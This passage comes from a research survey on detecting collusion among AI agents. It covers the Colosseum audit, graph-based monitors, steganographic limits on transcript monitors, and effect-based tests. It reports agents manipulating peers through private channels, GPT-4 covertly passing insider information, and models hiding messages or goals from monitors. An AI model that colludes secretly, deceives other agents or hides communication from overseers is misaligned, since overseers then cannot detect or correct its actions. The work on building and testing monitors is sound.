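where m is the share of agents favouring A minus the share favouring B. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. Suppose 60% of the group favours A, so that m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and picks A half the time. With β = 1 it picks A 60% of the time, which merely preserves the existing majority. With β = 3.5 it picks A 80% of the time, so the majority grows until almost everyone agrees.

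Larger groups need a higher β to reach full agreement (about 3.5 for 1,000 agents), but for most models β falls as the group grows. The largest group that could readily agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

The thousand agents that made the same choice looked highly organised, but they had no joint plan, because no agent was pursuing a goal that depended on the rest. Their choices would still fail any test of independence, since each agent saw what the others had chosen. A bad outcome doesn't prove that there was a joint plan either. De Marzo told ScienceAlert (*1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, 2026) that in newer work, groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful states purely through conformity.

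Given this objection, matching behaviour alone cannot establish collusion. An observer has to rule out shared information, shared habits and copying, and each requires a different check.

### Accounting for shared information

If agents may be reacting to the same facts, the observer can hold those facts fixed and measure how far the agents' behaviour still matches. Suppose two honest members of a grants committee each vote for 90% of strong proposals and 10% of weak ones, and half the proposals are strong. They decide separately but vote the same way 82% of the time, so the mutual information between their votes is 0.32 bits. That is almost as high as for the rock-paper-scissors player who copied a partner in half the rounds. But among strong proposals alone, or weak ones alone, the mutual information is zero. Bajari and Ye's test of conditional independence applies the same idea to bids.

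This check depends on having the right list of facts, as the missing variable for state experience showed. Including too many facts can also hide collusion. Bajari and Ye mention rings that used the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was to win. An observer who held the phase of the moon fixed would remove the correlation that revealed such a ring. The list should therefore contain only facts that give an honest agent a reason to act differently. A strong correlation between the agents' actions and any other fact is itself suspicious.

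To account for copying, the observer also needs a record of what each agent could see. One such record survives from June 2026, when thousands of AI agents used a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. De Marzo, Albore and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, could follow the agents' decisions because the record includes what each agent could see before it wrote.

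### Comparing with agents that cannot collude

An observer can measure a model's habits, which don't appear in any list of public facts, by running the same model where collusion is impossible. Calvano and colleagues did this by removing their programs' memory or making them short-sighted. Language models have no setting for short-sightedness. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original prompt, and more plans mentioned price wars. Removing the rival's past prices from the prompt would probably make a better baseline, because a seller can't punish a price cut that it never sees. If prices stayed just as high, the model's habits would be enough to explain them.

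The comparison groups should be as large as the real one. *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, from City St George's, describes an experiment in which individual Llama agents preferred one of two labels, but only groups of six or more settled on the other. Testing agents alone or in pairs would therefore have given the wrong idea of how a larger group behaves when it isn't colluding.

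### Intervening

The most informative check is to change one agent's behaviour and watch the others. This also tests causality, which Rose and colleagues dropped from their definition of collusion because replaying events is so difficult. Forcing a price cut doesn't require a replay, only control of one seller for a short time. Different explanations for a high price predict different responses:

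| Why both sellers charge a high price | What follows a forced cut by one of them |
|---|---|
| They react to the same news, or share a habit | The other seller's price does not change |
| They imitate each other's prices | The other seller follows, and nothing pulls prices back to the old level |
| They have not yet learned to undercut each other | The other seller cuts too, and prices head toward the competitive level |
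| They are colluding tacitly | The other seller cuts too, and then both return to the old high price |

Matching a rival's price cut is weak evidence of collusion by itself. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller that cared only about its next sale would respond to a rival's price of 1.58 by charging about 1.52, even less than the colluding program charged. The return to 1.78 is harder to explain without collusion. With a rival at 1.55, the same seller would charge about 1.50 and have no reason to raise its price.

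In a simulation, researchers can repeat this test as often as they like, and Calvano and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 sessions. A regulator watching a real market may get only one attempt, while costs and demand are also changing. It may also control none of the sellers, in which case it can study accidental price cuts instead of forced ones. For example, if a data-entry error makes one shop's price far too low for a day, its rivals' prices over the following week are some of the best evidence the regulator will get.

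## When agents' words and actions disagree: the Colosseum audit

An overseer of AI agents can often read their messages as well as watch their actions, but the two sometimes disagree. Agents can plot together and then act much as honest colleagues would, or keep their messages innocent while taking the best work for themselves. *Colosseum*, by Nakamura, Kumar, Das and colleagues, assesses messages and actions separately. A language model rates how collusive the messages look, and a formula uses the actions to calculate whether the suspected colluders gained an advantage.

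### Calculating who came out ahead

The formula needs a task in which every possible outcome has a known score, so Nakamura and colleagues use distributed constraint optimisation problems. In these problems, each agent controls certain choices, each with a limited list of options, and scoring rules give points for particular combinations. The agents' job is to maximise the total score. Each may know only part of the problem, so they have to talk to each other.

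For example, suppose agents A, B and C each book their own employer into the morning or afternoon session of a planning day. Each employer gets 2 points for each colleague in the same session. A's employer gets another 7 points for coming in the morning, and B's and C's get another 3 each for coming in the afternoon. The best of the eight possible outcomes is for all three employers to come in the morning, which gives a total of 19 points.

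B and C would do better if everyone came in the afternoon. They agree on this privately and tell A, falsely, that the morning session is full, so A books the afternoon too. The total is now 18. Overall regret, the best possible total minus the actual one, is 1 point, or about 5% of the best total.

This small loss doesn't show who caused it or who gained. For that, the audit also calculates each agent's own regret:

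regret of an agent = best reward it could have had by changing only its own choice − reward it got

A got 4 points and could have had 7 by coming alone in the morning, so its regret is 3. B and C got 7 points each and would have got nothing in the morning, so they have no regret. The coalition's advantage compares the two groups:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

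Here it is 3 − 0 = 3. The same calculation for four of the possible outcomes gives:

| Outcome | Rewards of A, B and C | Overall regret | A's regret | Average regret of B and C | Advantage of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All come in the morning | 11, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All come in the afternoon | 4, 7, 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only A comes in the morning | 7, 5, 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A comes in the afternoon | 0, 2, 2 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

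The third row shows a problem that the advantage measure misses and only the overall regret detects. If A ignores the lie and comes in the morning, B and C still gain a point each compared with the best outcome, and A loses 4. But B and C's advantage is 0, because A has already made the best choice left to it.

Nakamura and colleagues describe colluders as maximising (1 − λ) × team score + λ × hidden goal, where λ ranges from 0 for a loyal agent to 1 for one that ignores the team. If B and C's hidden goal is their own combined reward, they value the morning outcome at 19 − 11λ and the afternoon one at 18 − 4λ. They therefore prefer the afternoon once λ is above 1/7, so slight disloyalty is enough to change the plan. The researchers call collusion unprompted when the agents' instructions set λ to 0 but the agents behave as though it were higher.

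Because the scoring rules are known, an auditor can calculate what would have happened if B had chosen differently, without the replays that made causality hard for Rose and colleagues to test. But the calculation holds everyone else's choices fixed, so the auditor can't use it to work out what A would have done if nobody had lied to it.

### How the audit works

Nakamura and colleagues used three simulated workplaces. In Jira, named after a program for tracking software projects, agents claim tasks such as writing, testing or reviewing code. The team gains points for each task an agent claims, and more if the task is urgent. It loses points when an agent lacks the skill or time for its task, or when two agents claim the same one. In Hospital, agents for each department schedule patients while another agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. In Meeting, agents agree on meeting times,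 and some of their other commitments are private.

The agents take turns posting on a shared message board and then act. In the main Jira test there were six agents, all running on the same model, and the researchers picked two of them as the possible coalition. They compared several conditions:

- In the baseline, everyone used the shared board and had ordinary instructions.
- In the control condition, the pair also had a secret channel, but their instructions stayed the same.
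- In the remaining conditions, the instructions told the pair that they were a secret coalition. The simplest version asked them only to maximise their joint reward, and others told them to deceive and manipulate the rest.

The control condition tests for unprompted collusion. An early version of the audit covered six models and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the messages. The judge rated each conversation from 0 to 5 on three questions, and the researchers averaged the ratings. One question was whether collusion had occurred, and the other two were about plans to tamper with other agents' decisions or to deceive them.

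### Three patterns of collusion

In this first comparison, giving two agents a secret channel led to three different patterns:

| Pattern | Judge's rating | Coalition's advantage | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct collusion | Rose | Rose | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini |
| Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" | Rose | Did not rise | Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Hidden collusion | Did not rise | Rose | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini |

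Some of the private messages were plainly manipulative. In one Jira run with Kimi K2 Instruct, an agent called Zelda saw that Francesco had just chosen a programming task. Zelda told its partner that it would claim the same task on the main board to push Francesco into testing instead, although nobody had told the pair to collude.

Kimi's colluders still gained little. To check whether other agents had already taken the good tasks, the researchers let the colluders act first. They also calculated regret using only the tasks still free on each agent's turn. The colluders did no better by either test. Better tasks were available, but the colluders didn't take them. More aggressive instructions didn't help either, as Kimi K2 Instruct gained a larger advantage when told only to maximise the pair's reward than when also told to deceive and manipulate.

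The revised version of *Colosseum* covers nineteen models and reports that most show some tendency to collude when given a secret channel. But in an appendix analysis, the channel reliably raises the judge's ratings but not the coalition's advantage. There is therefore much stronger evidence that these pairs talk in ways a judge finds suspicious than that they benefit from the channel.

Even some of the higher ratings have an innocent explanation. In one unprompted private message, an agent tells its partner which task it wants and suggests that they avoid duplicating each other's work, as honest colleagues often do. But the judge's scale lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so using a private channel may raise the rating regardless of what the agents say in it.

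### Why one measure of harm isn't enough

The Hospital experiments compared coalitions with different aims. Some tried to benefit themselves while keeping the hospital running normally, some to benefit themselves whatever the damage, and others only to cause damage. Coalitions that included the provisioner usually succeeded, because it controlled the supplies everyone else needed. Coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

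When the provisioner's coalition sought its own benefit, it gained an advantage while overall regret stayed close to the level of honest teams, so an overseer who looked only at the hospital's total performance would have missed the collusion. When the coalition wanted only to cause damage, overall regret rose sharply and the colluders suffered too, so looking for agents who had profited would not have exposed them. An action-based monitor therefore needs to measure both overall regret and whether any agents gained an advantage, and it should watch powerful agents such as the provisioner most closely.

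The researchers also varied how colluders influenced the others. Some presented a bad choice as helpful, some claimed to be in charge, and some offered a favour in return for another. In Jira, all these tactics reduced the coalition's regret in most of the networks tested. But claiming authority or trading favours was more likely to raise the whole team's regret, because the colluders tended to choose the same attractive task. Presenting bad choices as helpful caused fewer such clashes and would have been harder to notice in the results.

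Lies could spread without doing much damage. In Meeting, several agents repeated the same false claim about one victim, such as that the victim was away all week. In most networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars, but the team's score was less sensitive to that number. When each liar picked a different victim, the score fell further, although few agents in well-connected networks believed the claims. The number of agents who believe a lie is therefore a poor measure of the harm it has done.

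### What the mismatches mean for a monitor

A transcript monitor would miss hidden collusion but raise an alarm about collusion on paper. That alarm is false if the overseer wants to know whether to reverse a decision, since nothing needs reversing. But it is a useful warning if the overseer is deciding whether to trust these agents with more power, because a more capable model might carry out the plot that failed.

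A monitor that looks only at actions has the opposite weakness. It would miss a plot that failed. If a plot succeeded, the monitor could show that two agents had gained an advantage, but not how they had done it.

Running both monitors is easier than combining their results. If each monitor flags 5% of innocent episodes and their mistakes are independent, raising an alarm when either one flags an episode would nearly double the false-alarm rate, to 9.75%. Requiring both to flag it would reduce the rate to 0.25%, but would miss hidden collusion and collusion on paper, which may each trigger only one monitor. It is better to respond differently to each monitor's alarms. If the messages look suspicious, the overseer can delay the agents' actions and check them. If two agents keep doing well with no suspicious messages, the overseer can look for an unmonitored channel or a disguised meaning in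 the messages.

Combined evidence is most useful when the overseer can connect a particular message to a particular action. Zelda predicted in a message that Francesco would give up the task. If Zelda then claimed it and Francesco switched to testing, that would be much stronger evidence than a high rating for the conversation and a high advantage for the pair. To make this connection, the overseer needs a log of who could read each message and when each agent made its choice.

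*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a monitor that makes this kind of connection for agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. It links each private exchange to the public bids that follow and estimates how much the exchange changed them. In a simulated auction, its AUROC averaged 0.993 when all the bidders ran on the same model, but 0.854 when they ran on different ones.

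Reading the secret channel is sometimes enough to detect collusion. In another *Colosseum* experiment, pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents had instructions to collude in Jira. A second copy of the model read their private messages and reported any coalition on the shared board. The coalition's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 matched pairs of runs. But the monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even one that affected no one else, so it would also have flagged two honest agents agreeing to avoid duplicate work.

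### When incompetence looks like collusion

The last row of the planning-day table involves no plot. A misreads its calendar and comes in the afternoon, while the others correctly come in the morning. B and C get an advantage of 8, far more than the 3 they got by lying, even though they each lost 2 points because of A's mistake. The formula cannot distinguish a victim from an agent that made a bad choice on its own.

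The formal definition has the same problem. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition Δ-collusive if its choices reduce the team's score by at least some amount Δ. Unlike the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, this doesn't require the colluders to gain anything. Two agents that could have coordinated but just made bad choices would count as Δ-collusive.

A secret channel may also give an honest pair an advantage, because the extra conversation helps the two agents avoid claiming the same task and learn which tasks suit them. This could explain some of the hidden collusion, especially with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose messages mostly stated briefly which task an agent wanted and why. A fairer baseline would give the pair the same number of extra messages on the shared board, where everyone could read them. If the pair's advantage disappeared, secrecy would be the likely cause.

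Advantage also varies by chance between runs. In the experiment with the second copy of GPT-5.4-mini, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall in advantage runs from 0.7 to 6.1. With 40 pairs of runs, this implies a standard deviation of about 8.4 for the individual differences, more than twice the average fall. If the differences follow a bell curve, the unmonitored colluders would have had the higher advantage in only about two thirds of the pairs. So the measure can show that a type of coalition gains on average, but it is weak evidence about a single episode.

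The audit also depends on knowing which agents to compare, and the researchers chose the pair themselves. An overseer who didn't know the coalition could calculate the advantage of all 15 pairs among six agents, but unless every agent had the same regret, some pair would always show an advantage. A high score would suggest a coalition only if it exceeded the highest scores found in many runs without one.

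Finally, someone has to write the team's goal as a formula and find the best possible outcome. An agent's own regret takes little computation because only its own options vary, but the best joint outcome can be much harder to find. If each agent can choose one of ten tasks or do nothing, six agents have about 1.8 million possible combinations of choices. Twenty agents with thirty tasks have about 7 × 10^29. In some problems, efficient algorithms can avoid checking them all. Where these algorithms can't find the true optimum, Nakamura and colleagues suggest comparing the team's result with what the same team achieves without collusion. That baseline requires a team known to be honest, and it includes any mistakes the honest team makes.

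For many real tasks, nobody has the formula. A grants committee exists to decide which proposal is better when people disagree, and an overseer would have to settle that question before calculating regret. The formula must also account for harmful side effects. If two agents schedule a meeting perfectly but leak someone's calendar, regret stays at zero unless the formula penalizes leaks and something detects them.

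### Looking for patterns in who talks to whom

Some monitors represent the agents' interactions as a graph of points joined by links instead of using a formula. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one point for each agent or tool and one link for each message or tool use. A language model checks whether each agent keeps to its role and whether each message contains suspicious instructions. The system also compares chains of links with a library of known attack paths, because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together.

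In one test, a text file included a note that it could only be read by running it as a program. A team of agents ran it, and the program sent one of the user's files to an outside server. The monitor traced the whole chain. In another test, an email tricked an assistant into forwarding a malicious link. This followed the same path through the graph as an ordinary automatic reply, so the monitor had to examine the messages' content too.

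He et al. say their framework can identify collusion, but their case studies involve outsiders manipulating honest agents rather than agents that have formed a secret coalition. The library of attack paths also has the usual weakness of a plan library.

Other graph methods look for agents that differ from the rest. *INFA-Guard* (2026) uses a graph of who can send messages to whom to limit the spread of malicious content. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares detectors, including one that flags agents whose messages don't fit well with their neighbours'. That detector could catch a lone saboteur, but if three of five committee members were colluding and echoing one another, it might flag an honest dissenter instead.

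Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, look for suspicious groups instead. Their monitor labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning one or just giving information. For one type of attack, it then scores each close-knit group:

suspicion = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression

Loyalty is the average strength of support between members, aggression is how strongly they question outsiders who disagree, and α sets the balance between the two. Two committee members who endorse each other's doubts and attack anyone who defends the first proposal would score highly, but so would two honest reviewers who had both found a serious error in that proposal's budget.

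Because of this ambiguity, the system then asks the suspects a decoy question, chosen because malicious and honest agents answered it differently in simulations. In tests with three scripted types of attack, average accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%. For attacks in which colluders faked a consensus, the graph alone gave 63.4% accuracy, and adding the decoy questions raised this to 83.2%. Two of the five agents were attackers, so if accuracy was measured per agent, labeling every agent innocent would have scored 60%. Most of the useful evidence in that test came from intervening, in this case by questioning the suspects, as it did when Calvano and colleagues forced a seller to cut its price.

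## The prisoners' problem: messages designed to hide their meaning

In *Colosseum*'s cases of hidden collusion, two agents gained an advantage although a judge saw nothing wrong with their messages. One possible explanation for such a pattern is that the messages have a second meaning that the overseer can't read. Cryptographers have studied this possibility since 1984, when Gustavus Simmons described two accomplices in widely separated cells. They can communicate only by letter, and the people who carry the letters work for the warden. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, but he reads them all and insists that they look innocuous. The prisoners have to use these letters to agree on an escape plan.

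In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons summarises his finding that the prisoners could send hidden messages if they accepted weaker protection against forgeries. He also found that, under reasonable conditions, merely detecting these messages could be as hard as breaking the cryptography the prisoners used. In a group of AI agents, the colluding agents are like the prisoners, and a monitor reading their transcripts is like the warden.

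### The most that any detector can catch

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a letter and has to decide whether it is ordinary or carries a hidden message. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary letter has the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a message-bearing letter has that text. The relative entropy between the two is

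D = Σ P(x) × log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible letter. D is zero if the two kinds of letter have exactly the same distribution, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. Cachin calls a hiding scheme e-secure if D is at most e bits.

Suppose 50% of ordinary letters mention the weather, 68% of letters with a hidden message do, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. Then D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.68) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.32) ≈ 0.10 bits.

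A limit on detection follows in three steps:

1. Any detector, however clever, sorts letters into two piles, "alarm" and "no alarm". Let α be its false-alarm rate and β the share of hidden messages that it misses.
2. Sorting can lose information but can't create it. The relative entropy between the piles is therefore no greater than the relative entropy between the letters, so α × log₂[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) × log₂[(1 − α) / β] ≤ e.
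3. If the detector never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the first term disappears. What remains is log₂(1/β) ≤ e, so β ≥ 2^(−e).

For e = 0.1, a detector with no false alarms can catch at most about 7% of hidden messages. Tolerating some false alarms doesn't help much. The inequality in step 2 implies that the detector can catch at most about 10% of hidden messages at a 1% false-alarm rate, and at most about 17% at a 5% rate. Real detectors may do worse. In the weather example, a warden who accepts no false alarms catches nothing, because innocent prisoners write about the weather too.

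The warden's prospects improve if the prisoners keep writing. When letters are independent of one another, their relative entropies add up, so n letters have a total of n × e bits. With e = 0.1, the limit falls quickly:

| Letters from one sender | Total relative entropy | Smallest possible share of hidden senders missed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 bits | 93% |
| 10 | 1 bit | 50% |
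| 50 | 5 bits | 3% |
| 100 | 10 bits | 0.1% |

By Stein's lemma, the best detector's chance of a miss shrinks at about this rate in the long run, for any fixed false-alarm rate above zero. For example, the warden could count how many of a prisoner's 100 letters mention the weather and raise an alarm if at least 63 do. He would wrongly accuse about 0.6% of innocent prisoners and catch about 88% of guilty ones. With a single letter and the same false-alarm rate, he would catch less than 1% of guilty prisoners.

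This calculation assumes that a sender hides something in every letter or in none. If only some letters carry a hidden message, the evidence builds up more slowly.

If e is zero, evidence doesn't accumulate, because n × e is zero for any n. The inequality then holds only if the detector flags hidden messages exactly as often as innocent ones, which means an AUROC of 0.5. More text, more computing power or a better monitor doesn't help if the monitor has access only to the text.

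### Who knows what ordinary text looks like

Whether colluders can reduce e to zero depends on what counts as ordinary text. Cachin points out that random-looking bits would be perfectly secure if prisoners normally exchanged random bits, but no warden would allow such letters. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that perfect hiding is possible when ordinary text comes from a source with limited memory, and that without some assumptions about ordinary text, the hiders face computational limits of their own. Cachin also describes a scheme that works even if the hiders don't know the exact distribution of ordinary text, provided that the text is a series of independent draws from the same source.

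Nobody knows the exact probability distribution of the words in a human letter, but a language model assigns a probability to every text it might write. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) cites work showing that these probabilities make it possible to hide information in a model's output with no statistical trace.

The overseer has a harder task, because it needs a sample of messages it knows to be innocent to learn what ordinary messages look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, call this circular for models' written reasoning, because the overseer can't yet tell innocent reasoning from the rest. Normal reasoning also varies between models. For instance, OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its chain of thought, and it is unclear whether these were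 an attempt to encode something or a harmless product of training.

### Secret collusion among language models

Motwani and colleagues say agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, the agents also use steganography to hide their communication in channels that look harmless.

They use simple arithmetic to explain why agents might hide the meaning of their messages. Suppose an agent's training rewards it for results and penalises it when someone catches it colluding. If collusion earns 10 points and getting caught loses 15, an honest agent scores 0, an open colluder scores −5 and a secret colluder scores 10. A penalty that applies only to detected collusion makes hiding more attractive, and optimising a badly specified objective like this can lead an agent to collude secretly even if it doesn't want to deceive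 anyone.

In tests by Motwani and colleagues, pairs of GPT-4 agents coordinated without alerting an overseer about 26% of the time. In a case study on insider trading, GPT-4 held confidential investment information and was told not to share it. It refused to give a user advice based on this information until the two had some shared knowledge that the overseer seemed to lack, and then it gave the advice covertly. The researchers still concluded that the models of the time couldn't use advanced techniques, and that monitoring together with standard security measures was likely to be effective. But they expected this to change, because stronger models evaded the overseer more often even when the overseer was equally capable.

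Results from 2026 suggest that models can now hide short messages but are still much less able to hide reasoning. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested the two separately. In the message test, 34 models had to hide a string of digits that the researcher supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 hid strings of eight separate single-digit numbers perfectly, but no model hid 16 or more digits exactly. In the reasoning test, five models had to solve a problem while appearing to write about something else. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was right, a monitor noticed nothing, and the model couldn't solve the same problem without the hidden reasoning. The success rate was at most 11% for any combination of model and problem type, and zero for most combinations.

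Colluders may not need hidden reasoning, though. Two members of a grants committee can think separately and then tell each other only which of two proposals to support, which takes a single bit. The newest evidence is about messages of roughly this size. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed on a confidential value with 98.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, while a monitor approved every final message. Some other models stayed near chance or wrote messages that the monitor blocked.

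Success rates like these are hard to interpret because they depend on both the sender and the receiver. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 7,200 texts by three smaller models and found 168 in which the hidden message was present but the receiving model missed it. A test that counts only successful deliveries would understate how well models can hide messages. It can also overstate how well they read them. When the researchers changed a hidden message by one character, Gemini 3.5 Flash reported the original message in 44 of 58 cases, so it wasn't simply reading the altered message.

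### Rewriting messages instead of detecting them

An overseer that can't tell which messages hide something could have another model rewrite all of them. This keeps the ordinary meaning but changes the wording, and it needs no detector. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tried it on 104 messages that used one type of hiding:

| When the system rewrites a message | Hidden messages that the receiver can't fully recover |
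|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 |
| Only when a detector set for few false alarms flags it | 1 of 104 |

The combination gave almost no protection because the detector failed, even though the rewriting worked. A more sensitive detector did better, but it caused the system to alter 35 of 104 clean messages. "Can't fully recover" is also a lenient standard, since part of a message may survive and that may be enough.

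Rewriting every message slows the agents down and can change details that matter to honest work. Motwani and colleagues also prove that it can't close every hidden channel. A faithful rewrite has to preserve a message's meaning, so an agent with any freedom in deciding what to say can still use that freedom to communicate secretly. To remove it, an overseer would have to know the task well enough to tell which choices were unnecessary.

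### Hints that need no code

Agents can also communicate covertly without a code, by making remarks that have both an innocent and a guilty reading. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why people do this, using the example of a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. The driver can accept the ticket, offer money openly, or hint that they might settle the matter on the spot.

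In their model, a corrupt officer takes the bribe if the offer's directness is above one threshold, and an honest officer makes an arrest if it is above another. If the honest officer's threshold is higher, a hint between the two will bribe a corrupt officer without leading an honest one to make an arrest. Let q be the share of officers who are honest, and let c₀, c₁ and c₂ be the costs of a bribe, a ticket and an arrest. The last column uses invented figures: a $50 bribe, a $200 ticket, a $5,000 arrest, and half the officers honest.

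| What the driver does | Expected cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | c₁ | $200 |
| Hints, between the two thresholds | q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀ | $125 |
| Offers money openly | q × c₂ + (1 − q) × c₀ | $2,525 |

With these costs, a hint is better than silence if any officers are corrupt, but an open offer is better than silence only if fewer than about 3% of them are honest.

The honest officer may understand the hint, but his threshold for acting on it is higher because some innocent drivers say the same thing, and a failed arrest could expose him to a charge of false arrest. When Pinker and colleagues gave both kinds of officer the same response, rising steadily with directness, a hint was never the driver's best choice, so the strategy depends entirely on the gap between the two thresholds.

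Like the honest officer, an overseer of AI agents does harm if it acts on a false alarm. It may also know less than the hint's intended recipient. Suppose two colluders on a four-member committee haven't identified each other yet, but each knows that it has exactly one accomplice. 60% of colluders and 10% of honest members would make a certain remark. A colluder who hears it from another member raises its estimate that this member is the accomplice from one in three to 75%. The overseer thinks that 1% of committees contain a pair of colluders, so its estimate that the speaker is a colluder rises from 0.5% to about 3%. Both reason correctly from the same remark, but only the colluder becomes confident enough to act.

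An accomplice who knows from earlier conversations how a speaker talks can get more from a remark than a monitor that reads it in isolation. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes a related experiment, in which listeners interpreted negated statements (such as "not good") differently depending on whether the speaker tended to leave loopholes.

There is early evidence of the same gap between language models and their monitors. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents tried to identify each other covertly. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 31 of 36 monitor set-ups caught fewer than half of the successful exchanges.

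### Keeping a goal ambiguous

Actions can be ambiguous in the same way. In research on deceptive planning, an agent predicts what goal an observer would infer from each possible action, and chooses actions that keep the observer unsure or mistaken. The observer in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) expects the agent to take roughly the most efficient path to its goal, as observers in inverse planning do. To mislead such an observer, an agent has to take a path that also makes sense for some other goal, and this is usually not the most efficient path to its own.

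*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a weighted sum that the agent minimises. The sum has one term for reaching the true goal, one for misleading the observer and, optionally, one for arriving on time. Giving more weight to deception leaves less for the other terms.

For example, someone might cross an open square toward one of two doors, both 100 metres ahead, one 30 metres to the left and the other 30 metres to the right. As long as the walker stays on the centre line, both doors are equally close and an observer can't tell which is the goal.

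| Where the walker turns toward the left door | Total distance | Extra distance | Distance left when the goal becomes clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 104 m | 0% | 104 m |
| After 50 m | 108 m | 4% | 58 m |
| After 80 m | 116 m | 11% | 36 m |
| After 100 m | 130 m | 25% | 30 m |

The walker can keep the goal ambiguous for a short time with only a small detour, but the detour grows the longer the walker does this, and the last 30 metres reveal the goal regardless. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) reports that Masters and Sardina showed that every path has a last deceptive point, and that within a certain distance of the goal deception is no longer worthwhile, so the agent should go straight to it.

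Their result assumes that the observer doesn't expect to be misled. A suspicious observer could notice that walking up the centre line is an inefficient way to reach either door, and treat the detour as evidence of deception. This works less well for language-model agents, which often take inefficient routes for no reason.

Seeing the end of the path helps an overseer only if there is time to respond and the final step is incriminating. Someone watching the square has 30 metres' warning. An agent that sends a confidential file to an outsider may give no warning, because the step that reveals its plan also does the harm. On the grants committee, the final step is a vote for the weaker proposal, and some honest members vote for it too.

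### Judging a message by its effect

Cachin's limit applies to an observer who sees only text. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is needlessly restrictive, because agents hide messages in order to get something done. If a message changes what the receiver does, the overseer can look for the change and doesn't have to find anything odd in the wording. Their test gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each of them performs a task with and without the message, and the overseer calculates

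steganographic gap = receiver's improvement − trusted model's improvement

In one experiment, a model learned to reason in code words while keeping track of a series of coin flips. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy, as the receiver, by 52 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a trusted model that didn't know the code words by only about 4. The gap of about 48 points was 92% of the receiver's improvement. When the trusted model was an identical copy of the receiver, the gap was close to zero. This test can work even when e is zero because it doesn't depend on whether the text looks unusual.

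The experiments simulated hidden reasoning, and the same model wrote and read it. Anwar and colleagues say that the method extends easily to two agents, but an overseer would then have to allow for gaps in understanding that have innocent causes. Two agents that have worked on a project for weeks will understand each other's shorthand better than a trusted model that is new to the project. Measuring the gap for pairs of agents known to be honest would show how large an innocent gap to expect.

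The choice of trusted model also affects the gap. If it is weaker than the receiver, it may benefit more from ordinary, readable help, which can make the gap negative. If it has more time to think, it may work out the code, which shrinks the gap but lets the overseer learn what the message means.

The overseer also has to choose the right task. With one set of partly encoded texts, the gap was near zero when the models had to solve the original problem, because the numbers were still readable, but large when they had to say whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. An overseer who tested only the first task would have found nothing. As with inverse planning, someone has to guess what the agents might be trying to do before the method can confirm it.

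The auction monitor in *Beyond the Transcript* uses a related idea. The monitor's AUROC stayed at 0.917 or higher in simulated markets with up to 100 bidders, all running on the same model.

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for their test. The overseer must be able to intercept and replay the message, the overseer must be able to observe the receiver's response safely, and the effect must appear during the test. A company that runs both agents can often meet the first two by giving the message to a copy of the receiver in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions do no harm, but it can't do this if the receiver belongs to someone else. The third condition is a problem even when the company controls both agents. The test would detect a hidden message about how to vote today, because the message would affect the copy's vote, but it would miss a promise to return the favour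 at next year's meeting. The overseer might learn of that promise only by comparing the two agents' votes over several years.

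## Reading collusion from inside the models: NARCBench

Cachin's limit on detecting hidden messages doesn't apply to an overseer who can also record the agents' activations. Rose and colleagues test whether activations reveal collusion, which they define as agents making contact and then each taking a harmful action. The November 2026 revision of their paper presents HELIOS, a statistical framework for combining measurements of individual agents into a judgment about the group, and NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks for testing HELIOS.

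### Training a probe

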